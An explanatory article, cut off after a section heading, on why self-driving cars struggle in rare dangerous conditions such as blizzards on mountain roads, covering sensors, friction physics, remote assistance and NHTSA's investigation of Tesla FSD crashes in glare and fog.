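# Self-driving cars in rare, dangerous conditions: why they are hard to make safe and how they are tested

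## How self-driving cars work and where they are allowed to drive

A self-driving car uses sensors, computers and software to do all the driving. The best-known are robotaxis, which carry paying riders around a city with nobody in the driver's seat. Waymo, the largest American operator, began in 2009 as Google's self-driving car project (Axios, *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). By September 2026 it was giving more than 500,000 rides a week in 15 US cities (설, *美 웨이모는 도쿄·中바이두는 런던…韓 자율주행 어디까지 왔나*, 2026). California alone had about 357,000 a week that month, according to state data (Hubbard, *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up*, 2026). Other American services are smaller. Robocab Radar's tracker page *Driverless taxis in Los Angeles* (2026) lists Zoox and Motional as running paid driverless rides in Las Vegas, and Tesla as carrying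 the public in San Francisco with an operator. In China, Baidu has completed millions of trips.

Self-driving cars handle ordinary city traffic well. They still fail in uncommon conditions such as floods, unusual road closures and heavy snow, partly because of how they work and partly because of the limits within which companies operate them.

Many of the features carmakers sell under names that suggest self-driving are only driver assistance. The standard vocabulary comes from ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), which sorts vehicle features into six levels, from 0 (no automation) to 5 (full automation). Levels 1 and 2 are driver assistance, in which a human supervises the equipment and does part of the driving. At Level 2 the equipment both steers and controls speed, but the driver must stay fully engaged at all times, as the US road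 safety regulator, NHTSA, explains in its *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*. From Level 3 upward, the equipment performs the whole "dynamic driving task", which covers steering, braking, watching the road, responding to events and planning manoeuvres. Engineers use the term "automated driving system" only for these higher levels. A Level 3 car still needs a person who can take over when something goes wrong, while a Level 4 car, such as a robotaxi, has to reach safety on its own.

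The levels describe how driving tasks are divided between the human and the system, not how well either performs them. ISO/SAE note that a driver who ignores the road while cruise control is on is still the driver. Tesla's "Full Self-Driving", which is sold to private owners, requires constant human supervision, so it counts as driver assistance despite its name.

### A left turn, step by step

A robotaxi turning left at a green light with no green arrow has to find a gap in oncoming traffic, carry out the turn and perhaps negotiate wordlessly with other people on the road. Nathaniel Fairfield, an engineer who led Waymo's work on driving behaviour, called such turns "one of the trickiest things you can do in driving" in Popular Science's *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike*.

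The process starts with three kinds of sensor, which Waymo describes on its website. Cameras pick up colour and detail, such as the green light, a turn signal or a road sign. Lidar sends out millions of laser pulses and times their return to measure the distance to each surface and build a three-dimensional picture of the junction. Radar uses radio waves to measure the distance and speed of the oncoming cars, and it keeps working in rain, fog and snow. The sensors overlap by design, so that when conditions stop one from working, another may still be usable.

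Next the computer has to work out where the car is. Satellite positioning can lose its signal, so Waymo's staff first map an area in detail, including kerbs, crosswalks and lane markings, and the car matches its live sensor readings to that stored map. For the left turn, the map shows the stop line, the oncoming lanes and the crosswalk on the far side. Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026) calls the map a "prior", an expectation that the sensors confirm or correct. The map frees computing power to deal with whatever has changed, such as a detour or a temporary stop sign.

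The third step is recognition, in which software groups the sensor readings into objects and labels them, for example as a van, a cyclist or a pedestrian. The labels can be wrong in ways engineers would not have anticipated. While mapping Los Angeles, Waymo (2020) came across hundreds of mannequins outside shops in the Fashion District, which software could mistake for pedestrians about to cross.

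The system then predicts what each object might do, usually as several possible paths. The van may continue straight or slow down to turn, and the pedestrian may wait or step out. A planner uses these predictions to choose a trajectory, which is a path and the speed at each point along it. Suppose the van is 60 metres away and travelling at 15 metres a second, so it will arrive in 4 seconds. If the robotaxi needs 4.5 seconds to clear the junction, it should wait. But if the sensors and software estimate the van's speed at only 12 metres a second, the gap appears to be 5 seconds long, and the planner sends the car into the van's path even though the planner itself is working correctly.

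Finally, control software turns the chosen trajectory into commands to the steering, brakes and motor. The cycle repeats many times a second, so the car changes its plan if a pedestrian steps out halfway through the turn. Waymo also runs separate software that checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it.

### Designs learned from end to end

Engineers call this kind of chain modular. They can inspect each link, so if the car turned in front of the van, they can look up the speed estimate and find the fault. But as the example shows, a mistake in recognition carries through to every later step, a weakness that *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (2026), a comparison of the two designs, also points out. *MTR-VP* (2025), a paper on path planning, adds that the links exchange only the information that engineers chose to pass along.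 A record of a pedestrian's position and speed, for example, doesn't show that she is looking at her phone.

An end-to-end design replaces the chain with a neural network. *WOD-E2E* (2025), which presents a Waymo dataset of unusual driving scenes, defines such a design as one that maps raw sensor input directly to driving commands. Training adjusts the network until its output resembles the good left turns in its data, so nobody has to write a rule about gaps in traffic. Tesla scrapped its older modular code for this approach, and the British company Wayve built its business on it. According to Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, conceded that the modular version was much easier to debug but said that writing human values into code had proved very difficult.

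Waymo's engineers argue that a single network is too opaque to trust. "Even the best AI models with trillions of parameters still hallucinate," Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs the company's onboard software, told Axios, adding that a car can't simply retry after an error. Waymo has a commercial interest in that argument, as Tesla and Wayve do in theirs, and the companies' designs differ less than their marketing suggests. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a system of three large networks. One fuses the sensor data quickly and locates objects. A second, which Waymo trained using Google's Gemini model, interprets the scene more slowly. In Waymo's example, the lane beside a burning vehicle may be physically clear, but the slower network can signal that the car should turn around. A third network combines the outputs of the other two and produces the car's trajectory.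 Engineers train all three together, using errors in the final output to adjust the earlier stages, so the system is trained end-to-end even though its structure is modular.

In rare situations, a learned system may pick up cues that no engineer thought to encode. But Phil Koopman, who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, suspects that end-to-end training makes bad behavior hard to remove once the network has learned it. He presents this as speculation in *Edge Cases and the Long Tail of Safety* and says the question is still unsettled.

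### The limits of operation, and what happens at them

No company offers a robotaxi that will drive anywhere in any weather. Each automated driving system has an operational design domain, meaning the operating conditions under which it "is specifically designed to function" (California DMV, *Order to Adopt*, the text of the state's 2026 regulations). These can include the type of road, the time of day and the weather. The most visible part is a boundary on a map. In October 2026, Waymo announced nearly 250 square miles of new territory across five areas within a week (Lambert, 2026, *Waymo adds nearly 250 square miles of robotaxi coverage in 5 cities*). The domain can also shrink, as it did in November when Waymo took its cars off freeways in every market after California banned them from freeways in the state.

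A car can detect some boundaries of its domain more easily than others. Its software can compare the car's position with the edge of the map at any moment. But it has no stored line for when heavy rain becomes a flood or wet asphalt becomes ice, and these changes can put a car outside its domain even if it stays in the same neighbourhood.

When the car cannot continue, because of a fault or because conditions are outside those it is designed for, it has to reach a minimal risk condition. The California DMV defines this as "a stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip cannot or should not continue. Waymo's cars have a second computer and duplicate steering and braking so that one failure does not prevent a controlled stop. How much a stop reduces the risk depends heavily on where it happens. A robotaxi that stops halfway through a left turn, for example, may be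 in the path of an oncoming vehicle.

Often the car can send a question to a human instead of giving up, which is called remote assistance. The person in the control centre might say whether a traffic light is working or suggest a path around an obstacle, but does not normally steer. California's rules separate this job from that of a "remote driver", who brakes and steers in real time. In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for 3,000 cars, or one for every 43, according to its *Advice, not control* (2026). They do not watch the cars continuously, and the system can reject their advice. The Star's *Waymo defends use of remote assistance workers in US robotaxi operations* (2026) reported that only a US-based team that handles crashes and other incidents could move a stopped car. Tesla is an exception. It told a Senate inquiry that its remote staff can drive a car at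 up to 10 miles an hour, according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators*.

All seven companies in that inquiry refused to disclose how often their cars need help. By Hubbard's account, the California data show that Waymo had 4.9 remote assistance stops per 1,000 miles in the third quarter of 2026. That is roughly one every 200 miles, often enough to make human help a routine part of the service.

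Remote help is poorly suited to sudden danger. At Waymo, the signal typically takes 150 to 250 milliseconds to travel one way, but Koopman points out that a person may need tens of seconds to understand a complicated scene. The van in the left-turn example arrives in four seconds. The software also has to detect that it needs help, and machine learning tends to be overconfident in situations it has not learned. Remote agents also make mistakes. Markey's office cites a federal investigation which found that a Waymo car illegally passed a school bus with its stop sign out after a remote agent supplied incorrect information. The system can reject bad advice, but that did not prevent the violation.

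### Ordinary driving and the long tail

These systems are well suited to ordinary driving. A robotaxi fleet repeatedly covers the same streets, using maps that show every kerb and signal. Each day adds thousands more examples of junctions, lane changes and pedestrians at crosswalks, so most of what a car encounters closely resembles something in its training data. Its sensors cover all directions at once, and its computer does not get drunk, tired or distracted. Such lapses account for much of the crash risk among human drivers, which helps explain why Waymo's crash record compares well with theirs.

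The remaining problem is the long tail, the very many kinds of situation that are each rare but together account for much of the danger. Suppose, as an invented example, that there are 10,000 kinds of unusual event and that a car meets each kind once in 100 million miles on average. The car would then meet an unusual event of some kind every 10,000 miles on average, which is less than a year's driving for many American motorists. Waymo's fleet was driving over four million miles a week in early 2026. At that pace it would meet about 400 such events a week, but any particular kind only about twice a year.

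How rare a situation is does not determine how dangerous it is. A street lined with mannequins is rare but nearly harmless, while left turns across traffic are dangerous and common. Whether a situation is new to the system depends on its training data, not on how often the situation occurs in the world. Koopman's team once found that an early recognition system had trouble detecting people in bright yellow clothing, apparently because its training data included no rainy days or construction zones. Raincoats are common, but they were new to the software. Koopman therefore defines an edge case as anything missing or under-represented in the training data, however often people encounter it.

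Ordinary things can also combine in a new way. A person with a hand on the pole of a stop sign may be a pedestrian waiting to cross, so the car should stop, let the person cross and then go. If the pole is not fixed in the ground, the person is probably a construction worker, and the car should wait until the sign flips to "slow". Even if a recognition system labels the person, the pole and the sign correctly in both scenes, the car could still do the wrong thing.

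Collecting more data is the obvious solution, but it is slow for events this rare. Until there is enough data, the car's response to something unfamiliar is hard to predict. Koopman notes that a system trained only on dry and wet roads may arbitrarily treat a damp road as one or the other. A frozen road is so different from the training data that the system has no basis for a response.

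## Driving a mountain road in a blizzard

Suppose a driverless car is descending a mountain road in heavy snow, on an 8% grade (a drop of 8 metres for every 100 metres travelled). Traffic has packed the snow hard, the car's sensors reach only about 40 metres ahead, and the road has no shoulder. Many mountain passes have similar conditions every winter.

Part of driving a mountain road in a blizzard is simple physics, which a computer can calculate faster than a person. But the calculation depends on inputs such as the road's grip and the position of whatever is ahead, which are hard to measure in snow.

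### How far the car needs to stop

Before a car begins to brake for an obstacle, it travels some distance while its sensors and software recognise the obstacle. This reaction distance is the car's speed multiplied by its reaction time. The car then travels further while braking, and on snow this braking distance is usually much longer than the reaction distance.

Braking distance depends on the friction coefficient, which is the grip between tyre and road as a fraction of the car's weight. With a coefficient of 0.7, the tyres can hold the car back with a force of up to 70% of its weight. On an 8% descent, gravity pulls the car forward with a force of about 8% of its weight, and the brakes have to cancel that before they slow the car at all. The deceleration is therefore g × (friction − slope), where g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. A car that slows steadily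 from speed v travels v² divided by twice its deceleration, so:

stopping distance = v × reaction time + v² ÷ (2g × (friction − slope))

At 50 km/h (v = 13.9 metres per second), a car needs about 14 metres to brake to a stop on a flat, dry road with a friction coefficient of 0.7. On the snowy descent, the coefficient is 0.2 and the slope offsets 0.08 of it, leaving 0.12, so the car needs 82 metres. On ice on the same slope, the coefficient is 0.1, which leaves only 0.02, and the car needs nearly 500 metres.

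The values for snow and ice match the peak figures in HPWizard's *Tire friction and rolling resistance coefficients*, a reference table on a website about car performance. The table lists dry asphalt at 0.80 to 0.90, so 0.7 is a little low for a good dry road. The value of 0.2 for packed snow also seems low, since an ordinary midsize car averaged 0.35 when braking on packed snow in the tests reported in *Vehicle Traction Experiments on Snow and Ice* (1996). On bare ice at −6°C, the car averaged 0.09, slightly below the value used here.

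These small differences matter a great deal on a downhill road because braking depends on the gap between friction and slope. The table below applies the formula to the 8% descent. The last column gives the highest speed at which the car can stop within the 40 metres it can see, assuming a reaction time of half a second.

| Surface | Friction | Braking distance from 50 km/h | Highest speed for stopping in 40 m |
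|---|---|---|---|
| Dry asphalt | 0.7 | 16 m | 69 km/h |
| Packed snow, as measured in 1996 | 0.35 | 36 m | 48 km/h |
| Packed snow, cautious value | 0.2 | 82 m | 33 km/h |
| Ice | 0.1 | 492 m | 14 km/h |
| Bare ice, as measured in 1996 | 0.09 | 983 m | 10 km/h |

On this descent, a drop in the friction coefficient from 0.1 to 0.09 doubles the braking distance, while on a flat road it would add only about a tenth. Braking distances on the descent are about 6 times the flat, dry figure on packed snow and 35 times on ice. For comparison, *Multipliers for Various Surfaces May Surprise You* (Lumetta and Roy Choudhury, 2022), a slide from a University of Illinois course, lists stopping distances on flat roads as 4.5 times the dry figure for packed snow and 9 times for ice.

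HPWizard lists the coefficient of friction of a sliding tyre on ice as 0.07, which is less than the slope of this road. If the wheels locked, the car would slowly speed up instead of stopping.

A car that assumes the road is packed snow might reasonably drive at 33 km/h. Suppose a stopped truck then appears at the limit of its sensors' range, and the road between them is ice. If the car starts braking half a second later, as hard as its tyres allow, it still hits the truck at about 30 km/h.

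### Less grip in a bend

To follow a bend, a car needs a sideways force of its mass times v² divided by the radius of the bend. The tyres can supply at most friction × weight. Setting the two equal gives the highest speed at which the car can hold the bend:

v = √(friction × g × radius)

A car can take a fairly tight bend, with a radius of 50 metres, at up to about 67 km/h on dry road, 36 km/h on snow with a friction coefficient of 0.2, and 25 km/h on ice. The car that picked 33 km/h on the straight would get round the bend on snow but leave the road on ice.

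Braking and turning use the same grip, but these limits assume that the tyres only turn the car. A common approximation treats the two forces as the shorter sides of a right-angled triangle whose longest side cannot exceed the total grip. Holding a steady speed on the descent takes braking of 0.08. On ice, where the total grip is 0.10, that leaves 0.06 for turning and lowers the limit in the bend from 25 to about 20 km/h.

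The same trade-off applies if something is blocking the road around the corner. At 33 km/h on packed snow, following this bend uses 0.17 of the available 0.2. By the triangle rule, about 0.105 remains for braking, and the slope takes 0.08 of that. The car would at first slow at only about a fifth of the rate possible on the straight. It would gain braking force as it slowed, but the speed that was just safe on the straight is too fast in the bend, even if the car can see the full 40 metres.

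### What the sensors can see

All of this assumes that the car detects an obstacle as soon as it comes within 40 metres. Lidar would normally do much of the detecting. In a snowstorm, some of its laser pulses hit flakes and return early, so the sensor records points in mid-air. In *Beyond the Snowflakes*, Yang and Bos (2026) studied recordings from winter drives in Michigan's Upper Peninsula. Flakes produced 9% of the lidar points on average and 28% in the worst scan.

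Software can try to delete the snow from a scan, but there is a tradeoff between leaving snow in and deleting real objects. *LIORNet* (Park and Shim, 2026) compared several filters on the same Michigan recordings. The paper's own neural network removed 92% of the snow points, but about a third of all the points it removed belonged to real objects. An older network, LiSnowNet, removed 84% of the snow, and about 95% of the points it removed were snow. At those average rates, in a scan with 10,000 snow points, the newer filter would leave 800 of them and delete about 4,500 points from real objects, while the older one would leave about 1,600 and delete around 430.

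Park and Shim argue that removing the snow matters more, since walls and road edges survived in their scans. That is plausible for large structures, which return thousands of points, but less reassuring for a fallen rock or a person beside a stranded car, either of which might return only a few. Both networks are fast enough to keep up with the sensor, whereas an older filter based on the spacing between points took 3.5 seconds per scan, during which a car at 33 km/h travels 32 metres. When Park and Shim tried that filter on snow they had recorded in South Korea, Sweden and Denmark, it deleted most of the real points because its settings did not suit the lidar.

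Yang and Bos found that five detection programs trained only on clear-weather data all detected cars better in heavier snow, contrary to what one might expect. They sorted 4,100 frames, containing about 30,000 labelled cars, by the amount of snow in the air and ran the programs on them. A second dataset, from Canada, showed the same trend, although the researchers first retrained the programs for a different lidar.

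When Yang and Bos filtered the falling flakes out of the Michigan data, scores rose by an average of 6.7% and the upward trend remained, so the falling snow was not helping. The cars in the snowier frames returned more laser points, probably because the snow lying on them made them bulkier and scattered light back to the sensor, whereas smooth paint can reflect it away like a mirror. Heavy snow may therefore make a parked car easier for lidar to find. The study covered only cars, so it did not test whether the same is true of pedestrians. It also counted only cars that people could label, so a car that did not appear in the data at all could not lower the score.

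Other results look much worse for lidar. The K-Radar dataset contains about 35,000 frames from cameras, lidar and radar in several kinds of weather. *RADE-Net* (Leitgeb, Puchleitner and colleagues, 2026) uses it to compare detection programs by average precision, a score out of 100 that falls when a program misses objects or reports ones that are not there. One lidar program scored 81.8 for cars in normal weather and 37.2 in heavy snow.

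The two findings may not conflict, because they come from different comparisons. Yang and Bos compared lighter snow with heavier snow, while the K-Radar figures compare snow with clear weather, across drives with different traffic at different distances. Both comparisons mix the effect of the weather with the effect of the scene, so neither reliably estimates how much snow would degrade a lidar on this mountain road.

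Radar copes with snow better than lidar because its longer waves pass between the flakes. Leitgeb and colleagues built a program that uses only radar, and it scored 60.7 in normal weather and 67.6 in heavy snow. The researchers attribute the higher score in snow to where the labelled cars happened to be in each kind of weather, so it doesn't mean that snow improves radar. The program still clearly outperformed the lidar programs in heavy snow.

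Radar gives a coarse picture, in which small objects return very few points and a bus can look much like a car. When Leitgeb and colleagues trained their program on several kinds of road user, it scored 57 for cars, 5.4 for pedestrians and 1.5 for bicycles. The dataset contains few pedestrians and cyclists, which partly explains the low scores, so more data might help. For now, a radar-only car on the mountain would have a decent chance of detecting a stopped truck but very little chance of detecting its driver standing in the road. One step in processing the radar data also took more than a second per frame, although the researchers had not yet tried to speed it up.

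Cameras give a self-driving car its most detailed view of its surroundings, but a blizzard can obscure much of it. Falling snow hides distant objects, a white road against a white sky offers little contrast, and snow or ice can cover the lens. A falling flake is gone by the next image, but ice on the lens stays until something removes it. Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, sorted the 58 drives in the K-Radar dataset by how much the camera could see. The camera had a clear view in 21 drives, a partly blocked view in 28, and no useful view in 9.

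In those nine drives, adding the camera made detection worse. A program that combined lidar and radar scored 59.0 for cars, but 55.6 when the camera was added in the usual way. A second program's score fell much further, from 38.8 to 25.4. (Park and colleagues used a stricter test of whether a detection counts, so their scores are not comparable with those of Leitgeb and colleagues.) A network trained mostly on useful images can keep relying on the camera even when its lens is frozen.

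Park and colleagues reduced the problem by training the software to estimate which parts of an image to trust. They labelled whole images as clear or blocked, and the network learned to compare what the camera showed at each spot with what lidar and radar measured there. This brought the first program's score back to 59.0 in the nine blocked drives and raised it from 78.4 to 82.1 where the view was partly blocked. Its score of 60.4 in heavy snow was the best in the comparison but still well below its 82.0 in normal weather.

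Overlapping sensors help less in a blizzard than when a single camera fails, because a blizzard can ice over the camera and fill the lidar's view with snowflakes at the same time. The car then has to rely on radar to detect small objects, which are the ones radar handles worst.

### Finding the road under the snow

The car also has to locate the road. Packed snow hides the lane markings, and because the road has no shoulder, a small sideways error could put a wheel over the edge. In principle, the car can find its position without the markings by matching its lidar readings to its stored map.

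Snowbanks make it harder for a car to locate itself on a map, but perhaps less than one would expect. For *Boreas Road Trip*, Lisus, Papais and colleagues (2026) repeatedly drove a car full of sensors along nine Canadian routes, covering 643 km in all. On a suburban route, they made a map on a clear day, then used it both on clear days and after a big snowstorm. The snowbanks increased the typical height error from 3 to 19 cm because the software mistook the top of the snow for the ground. The sideways error rose only from 1.4 to 2.5 cm, which is still accurate enough to stay in a lane without seeing it. Using a map made after the storm cut the height error to under 6 cm.

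Suburbs are an easy place for this, however, because houses and poles stick out above the snow. On a forest road, the same lidar software succeeded in only one of three test runs, even though a run could count as a success with errors of up to 3 metres, roughly the width of a lane. The difficulty there was foliage rather than snow. Radar matching succeeded in all three runs, but with typical sideways errors of about 36 cm. Some of that error may come from the satellite-based reference positions, which were off by up to 40 cm in the forest. The algorithms had also been tuned for suburbs and industrial areas. Lisus and colleagues did not test a mountain road in a snowstorm, which would combine changed snowbanks with few fixed landmarks.

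The nearest thing to such a test is a trial of a tracked robot in a subarctic forest. In *One year in a forest* (2026), the robot tried to repeat a route it had recorded 113 days earlier, but its lidar localisation failed in a ploughed area with snowbanks up to 3 metres high. An earlier report on such winter trials, *Toward Teach and Repeat Across Seasonal Deep Snow Accumulation* (2025), found that trees and other tall objects otherwise gave the lidar enough detail to localise. Banks that high would hide most of the landmarks a car's lidar uses.

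Radar, which seems the obvious backup, also has a weakness on hills. The robot's radar scanned a flat slice of its surroundings, so when the robot tilted where the ground dropped away, the scan no longer lined up with the map. The robot found its position again on level ground. A mountain road could tilt a car's radar in the same way at every change of gradient. Companies could avoid making a separate radar map by matching radar to an existing lidar map. *Dr-LiSA* (2026) proposes a method for doing this in three dimensions, but notes that earlier attempts are less accurate than matching lidar to lidar.

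A car could locate itself perfectly and still drive in the wrong place. Ploughs narrow roads, and drivers follow the ruts left by earlier traffic, which may not line up with the painted lane underneath. A car that keeps to the mapped lane could end up in deep snow at the edge or meet an oncoming car that is following the ruts. The forest robot had a similar problem when high banks along ploughed roads kept it from repeating its recorded path exactly, especially in turns.

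### Grip is hard to measure before it runs out

Grip between the tyres and the road is the most important number in calculating stopping distance, and the one the car is least able to measure. A tyre that is rolling normally behaves much the same on snow, ice or asphalt. It slips and reveals the limit of its grip only when the driver or the computer tries to apply more force than the surface can provide.

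If the car holds a steady speed on the descent without slipping, the friction coefficient is at least 0.08. The road could still be either ice or good packed snow. To stop within the distance it can see, the car can go no faster than 14 km/h on ice or 48 km/h on good packed snow.

Ojala (2026), in *Mapping Tire-Road Friction Coefficients Along Driven Trajectories*, tested how well software can estimate friction from sensors that most modern cars already have, such as satellite positioning, accelerometers and wheel-speed sensors. A simulated car drove over patches with different amounts of grip. Standard methods that estimate friction while the car is moving were wrong by 0.26 to 0.29 on average. These errors are larger than the friction coefficient of packed snow, so the estimates are useless in a blizzard. Adaptive versions, which ignore readings when the tyres are slipping too little to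 be informative, cut the average error to between 0.10 and 0.14.

An error of 0.10 is still very large on this road. If the true value is 0.2, the estimate could reasonably be 0.1 or 0.3. The computed braking distance from 50 km/h would be nearly 500 metres at 0.1 and 45 metres at 0.3.

Ojala's own method, FrictionMap, reduced the average error to 0.05. After the drive, the software finds the moments in the recording when the tyres slipped strongly, calculates the grip at each one and estimates the grip on the stretches between them. This is too late for the car that made the recording, but the next car could download the result and slow down before it reaches the ice. This could give connected fleets an advantage, because no single driver can draw on the experience of every vehicle that passed in the last hour.

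The results come from a simulation on perfectly flat ground, where the car deliberately braked, accelerated and steered hard so that its tyres would keep reaching their limit. Ojala expects the method to do worse with normal driving, which produces far fewer slips. Someone also has to drive the road first to make the map, which would go out of date quickly in a blizzard because wind, fresh snow or a passing plough can change the surface within minutes.

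The car could test the road's grip by braking briefly on a straight section, as careful human drivers sometimes do. But the test measures grip only under the tyres at that moment, and deliberately causing a slip is risky on a narrow road with a drop beside it.

Slipping also makes it harder to locate the car. Localisation software predicts how far the car has moved, then corrects that prediction against the map. In the subarctic forest trials, the robot didn't move as predicted on snow, so the software began each search for the robot's position in the wrong place. On the mountain road, the estimated position would therefore be least certain when the car started to slide towards the edge.

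### Stopping is not safe either

If the car gives up on this road, its minimal risk condition is a stop in the lane, because there is no shoulder.

If a human driver comes down behind the stopped car at 50 km/h, sees it at 40 metres and takes 1.5 seconds to react, only 19 metres are left for braking, and the collision happens at about 44 km/h. Hazard lights help only if the other driver can see them in time. Continuing at 14 km/h might well be safer than stopping if the car can still find the road, but both options are bad if it can't.

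Remote assistance may not solve this. A mountain valley may have a weak phone signal or none, and the people in the control centre would see the road through the same iced cameras. They might also be unable to send help quickly, because a tow truck or ambulance would have to come up the same road.

The passengers then have to wait in the cold. NHTSA's *Winter Weather Driving Tips* advises people in stranded cars to stay with the vehicle, put bright markers on it and keep the interior light on. If the car has an engine, they should clear snow from the exhaust pipe and run the engine only occasionally, to limit the risk of carbon monoxide poisoning. It also recommends carrying a shovel, sand, blankets, water and food. Someone who called a taxi for a short trip will probably have none of these, and there is no driver to dig the car out. In an electric car, the cold reduces the battery's output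 while the heating uses up its charge.

Each of these problems might be manageable alone. Slowing down is a reasonable response to both poor visibility and uncertain grip. But a slow car is more likely to be hit from behind, a stopped car even more so, and without a signal the car can't reach the person who was meant to help. Because one storm causes all of these failures, an estimate that treated them as independent would wrongly make the combination look extremely unlikely.

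### How human drivers cope

Human drivers face the same friction and 40 metres of visibility, and they crash too. NHTSA counts 365 fatal crashes in snow or sleet in the United States in 2024, and estimates that there were 24,383 crashes with injuries and 131,698 police-reported crashes of all kinds in those conditions. The Federal Highway Administration's *How Do Weather Events Affect Roads?* gives an average of 407 deaths and 34,206 injuries a year from freezing precipitation between 2019 and 2023.

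These figures cover crashes during snow, sleet or freezing rain. Ice stays on the road after the sky clears, so counting by road surface gives a higher number. An older Federal Highway Administration estimate puts deaths on snowy, slushy or icy pavement at over 1,300 a year.

Freezing precipitation accounts for about 2% of US crashes but only 1% of deaths. People drive more slowly in snow, so their crashes tend to be less violent, and many people stay at home, so these low figures probably do not mean that snow is safe. In heavy snow, average freeway speeds fall by 5% to 40% and traffic volumes by 30% to 44%. None of these sources gives deaths per mile driven in snow, which would be needed to compare a human driver with a self-driving car on this road.

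Many drivers don't slow down enough on snow and ice. According to the Ohio State Highway Patrol, unsafe speed was the listed cause of 21% of crashes on snow, ice or slush in the winter of 2023–24. Another 20% involved driving off the road, and 13% following too closely. After Ohio introduced speed limits that change with conditions, crashes during snow events fell by 42% even though there were more snowy days, the U.S. Department of Transportation (2023) reports. This before-and-after comparison can't rule out other causes, but the drop is consistent with the fact that braking distance grows with the square of speed.

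People can also choose not to drive, which is safer than relying on any amount of driving skill. FEMA's *10 Tips to Stay Safe on the Road this Winter*, from the US disaster-response agency, calls staying indoors the best way to stay safe in hazardous winter weather. NHTSA suggests postponing any trip that isn't essential. A robotaxi company can make the same choice for its whole fleet by excluding snow from the operational design domain, and whether driverless taxis now carry passengers in snow depends on what each company has approved. Excluding snow doesn't help a car that sets out in clear weather and meets a storm halfway down the mountain.

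### What a machine could do better

An automated car has some advantages on this road. It reacts faster than a human driver, although this helps less here than it would in a city. With a reaction time of half a second, the car can stop within 40 metres from speeds of up to 33 km/h, compared with 29 km/h for a human who takes 1.5 seconds to react. The difference is only 4 km/h because most of the stopping distance on snow is braking distance, which a faster reaction doesn't shorten.

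Consistency may matter more. Software with a cautious estimate of friction can calculate a speed and keep to it all the way down, without growing impatient or following the car in front too closely, the mistakes that appear in the Ohio figures. But if the software is confident in an estimate that is too high for ice, the car will keep just as steadily to a dangerous speed.

Radar can also detect objects beyond the 40 metres that a person can see. Leitgeb and colleagues evaluated their radar program on objects up to 72 metres away. If the car could reliably detect everything at that distance, it could drive at 45 km/h on packed snow and still stop in time. But the program was far better at detecting cars than people, so the safe speed still depends on how far away the car can detect a pedestrian or a rock. The extra range is better used to warn of stopped vehicles early than to drive faster.

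A tyre grips best just before it starts to slide. On HPWizard's figures for hard-packed snow, the coefficient of friction is 0.20 at that peak and 0.15 once the wheel has locked, which on this descent means braking distances of 82 and 140 metres. A computer can release and reapply the brakes many times a second to stay near the peak, but antilock brakes already do this for human drivers, who only have to keep pressing the pedal. An automated car can go further by planning the steering and braking together, so that it slows down before the bend and stays within the tyres' grip.

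*Online Slip Detection and Friction Coefficient Estimation for Autonomous Racing* (2025) is about measuring grip while a driverless car races. Such measurements are useful for a car that has begun to slide on a mountain, and machines may eventually outdo most human drivers at the limit of grip. But friction is easier to measure in racing, for the reason Ojala gives. A racing car pushes its tyres to the limit in corner after corner, so it keeps getting new readings. A taxi carrying passengers should almost never push its tyres that hard, so it may not get a clear reading of the ice until it is already sliding.

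## Tesla's driver assistance in glare, fog and dust

Unlike a driverless car on a mountain, a driver assistance system can rely on the driver to take over when conditions become difficult. This works only if the driver notices the problem, with or without a warning, and has time to act. Since October 2024, NHTSA has been investigating whether Tesla's Full Self-Driving (FSD) gives drivers the chance to do so when its cameras can't see well.

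### The crashes and the investigation

The only death among the crashes NHTSA has counted so far happened on Interstate 17 near Rimrock, Arizona, in November 2023. Two vehicles had collided in blinding sun. Johna Story, 71, got out of a Toyota 4Runner to help direct traffic, and a Tesla Model Y using FSD hit the 4Runner and killed her. EnergyCapitalHTX reported that police said the sun was in the Tesla driver's eyes. Carscoops described video from the car in which direct sunlight obscures the road. Tesla later settled a lawsuit brought by Story's daughter, according to TTNews' *Tesla settles lawsuit tied to fatal 2023 FSD crash in Arizona*.

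NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation on 17 October 2024, covering an estimated 2,410,002 vehicles. *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (NHTSA, 2024) lists four crashes in which a Tesla using FSD had entered an area where conditions such as sun glare, fog or airborne dust reduced visibility. One was the Arizona crash, and another injured someone. The agency wanted to learn how well FSD detects and responds to such conditions, whether similar crashes had happened, and what Tesla had changed in response.

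By March 2026 the count had risen to nine crashes. NHTSA upgraded the case to an engineering analysis, the last investigative stage, and widened it to an estimated 3,203,754 vehicles. In the crashes it had reviewed, the software either failed to detect common conditions that impaired the cameras or gave no alert until immediately before impact, according to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026). Tesla's answers revealed more crashes, in each of which FSD lost track of a vehicle ahead or never detected it.

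Tesla began developing an update to its warning software on 28 June 2024, the day after it submitted its report on the Arizona crash and seven months after the crash. According to Tesla's analysis, the update might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA is also examining six more recent incidents.

Nine crashes among more than three million vehicles is a small number, though probably an undercount. Tesla told the agency that limits in its data and labelling prevented it from identifying crashes consistently. Nobody can calculate a crash rate, or compare it with that of human drivers, without knowing how far people drove with FSD in glare or fog. Human drivers also crash in these conditions, as happened with the two vehicles that Story stopped to help.

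In July 2026, NHTSA sent Tesla 24 requests in *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), including one for monthly mileage in each driving mode. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026), dated 6 August, gave Tesla until 23 September to complete eight of its answers. The memo is the newest public document in the case. NHTSA had published no closing notice or recall by early December, so the case appeared to be still open.

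Outsiders may never see much of the evidence. NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025) records that Tesla requested confidentiality for an entire earlier reply, so no public version exists. *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) describes a similar problem with redacted federal crash records.

### Detecting that the cameras can't see

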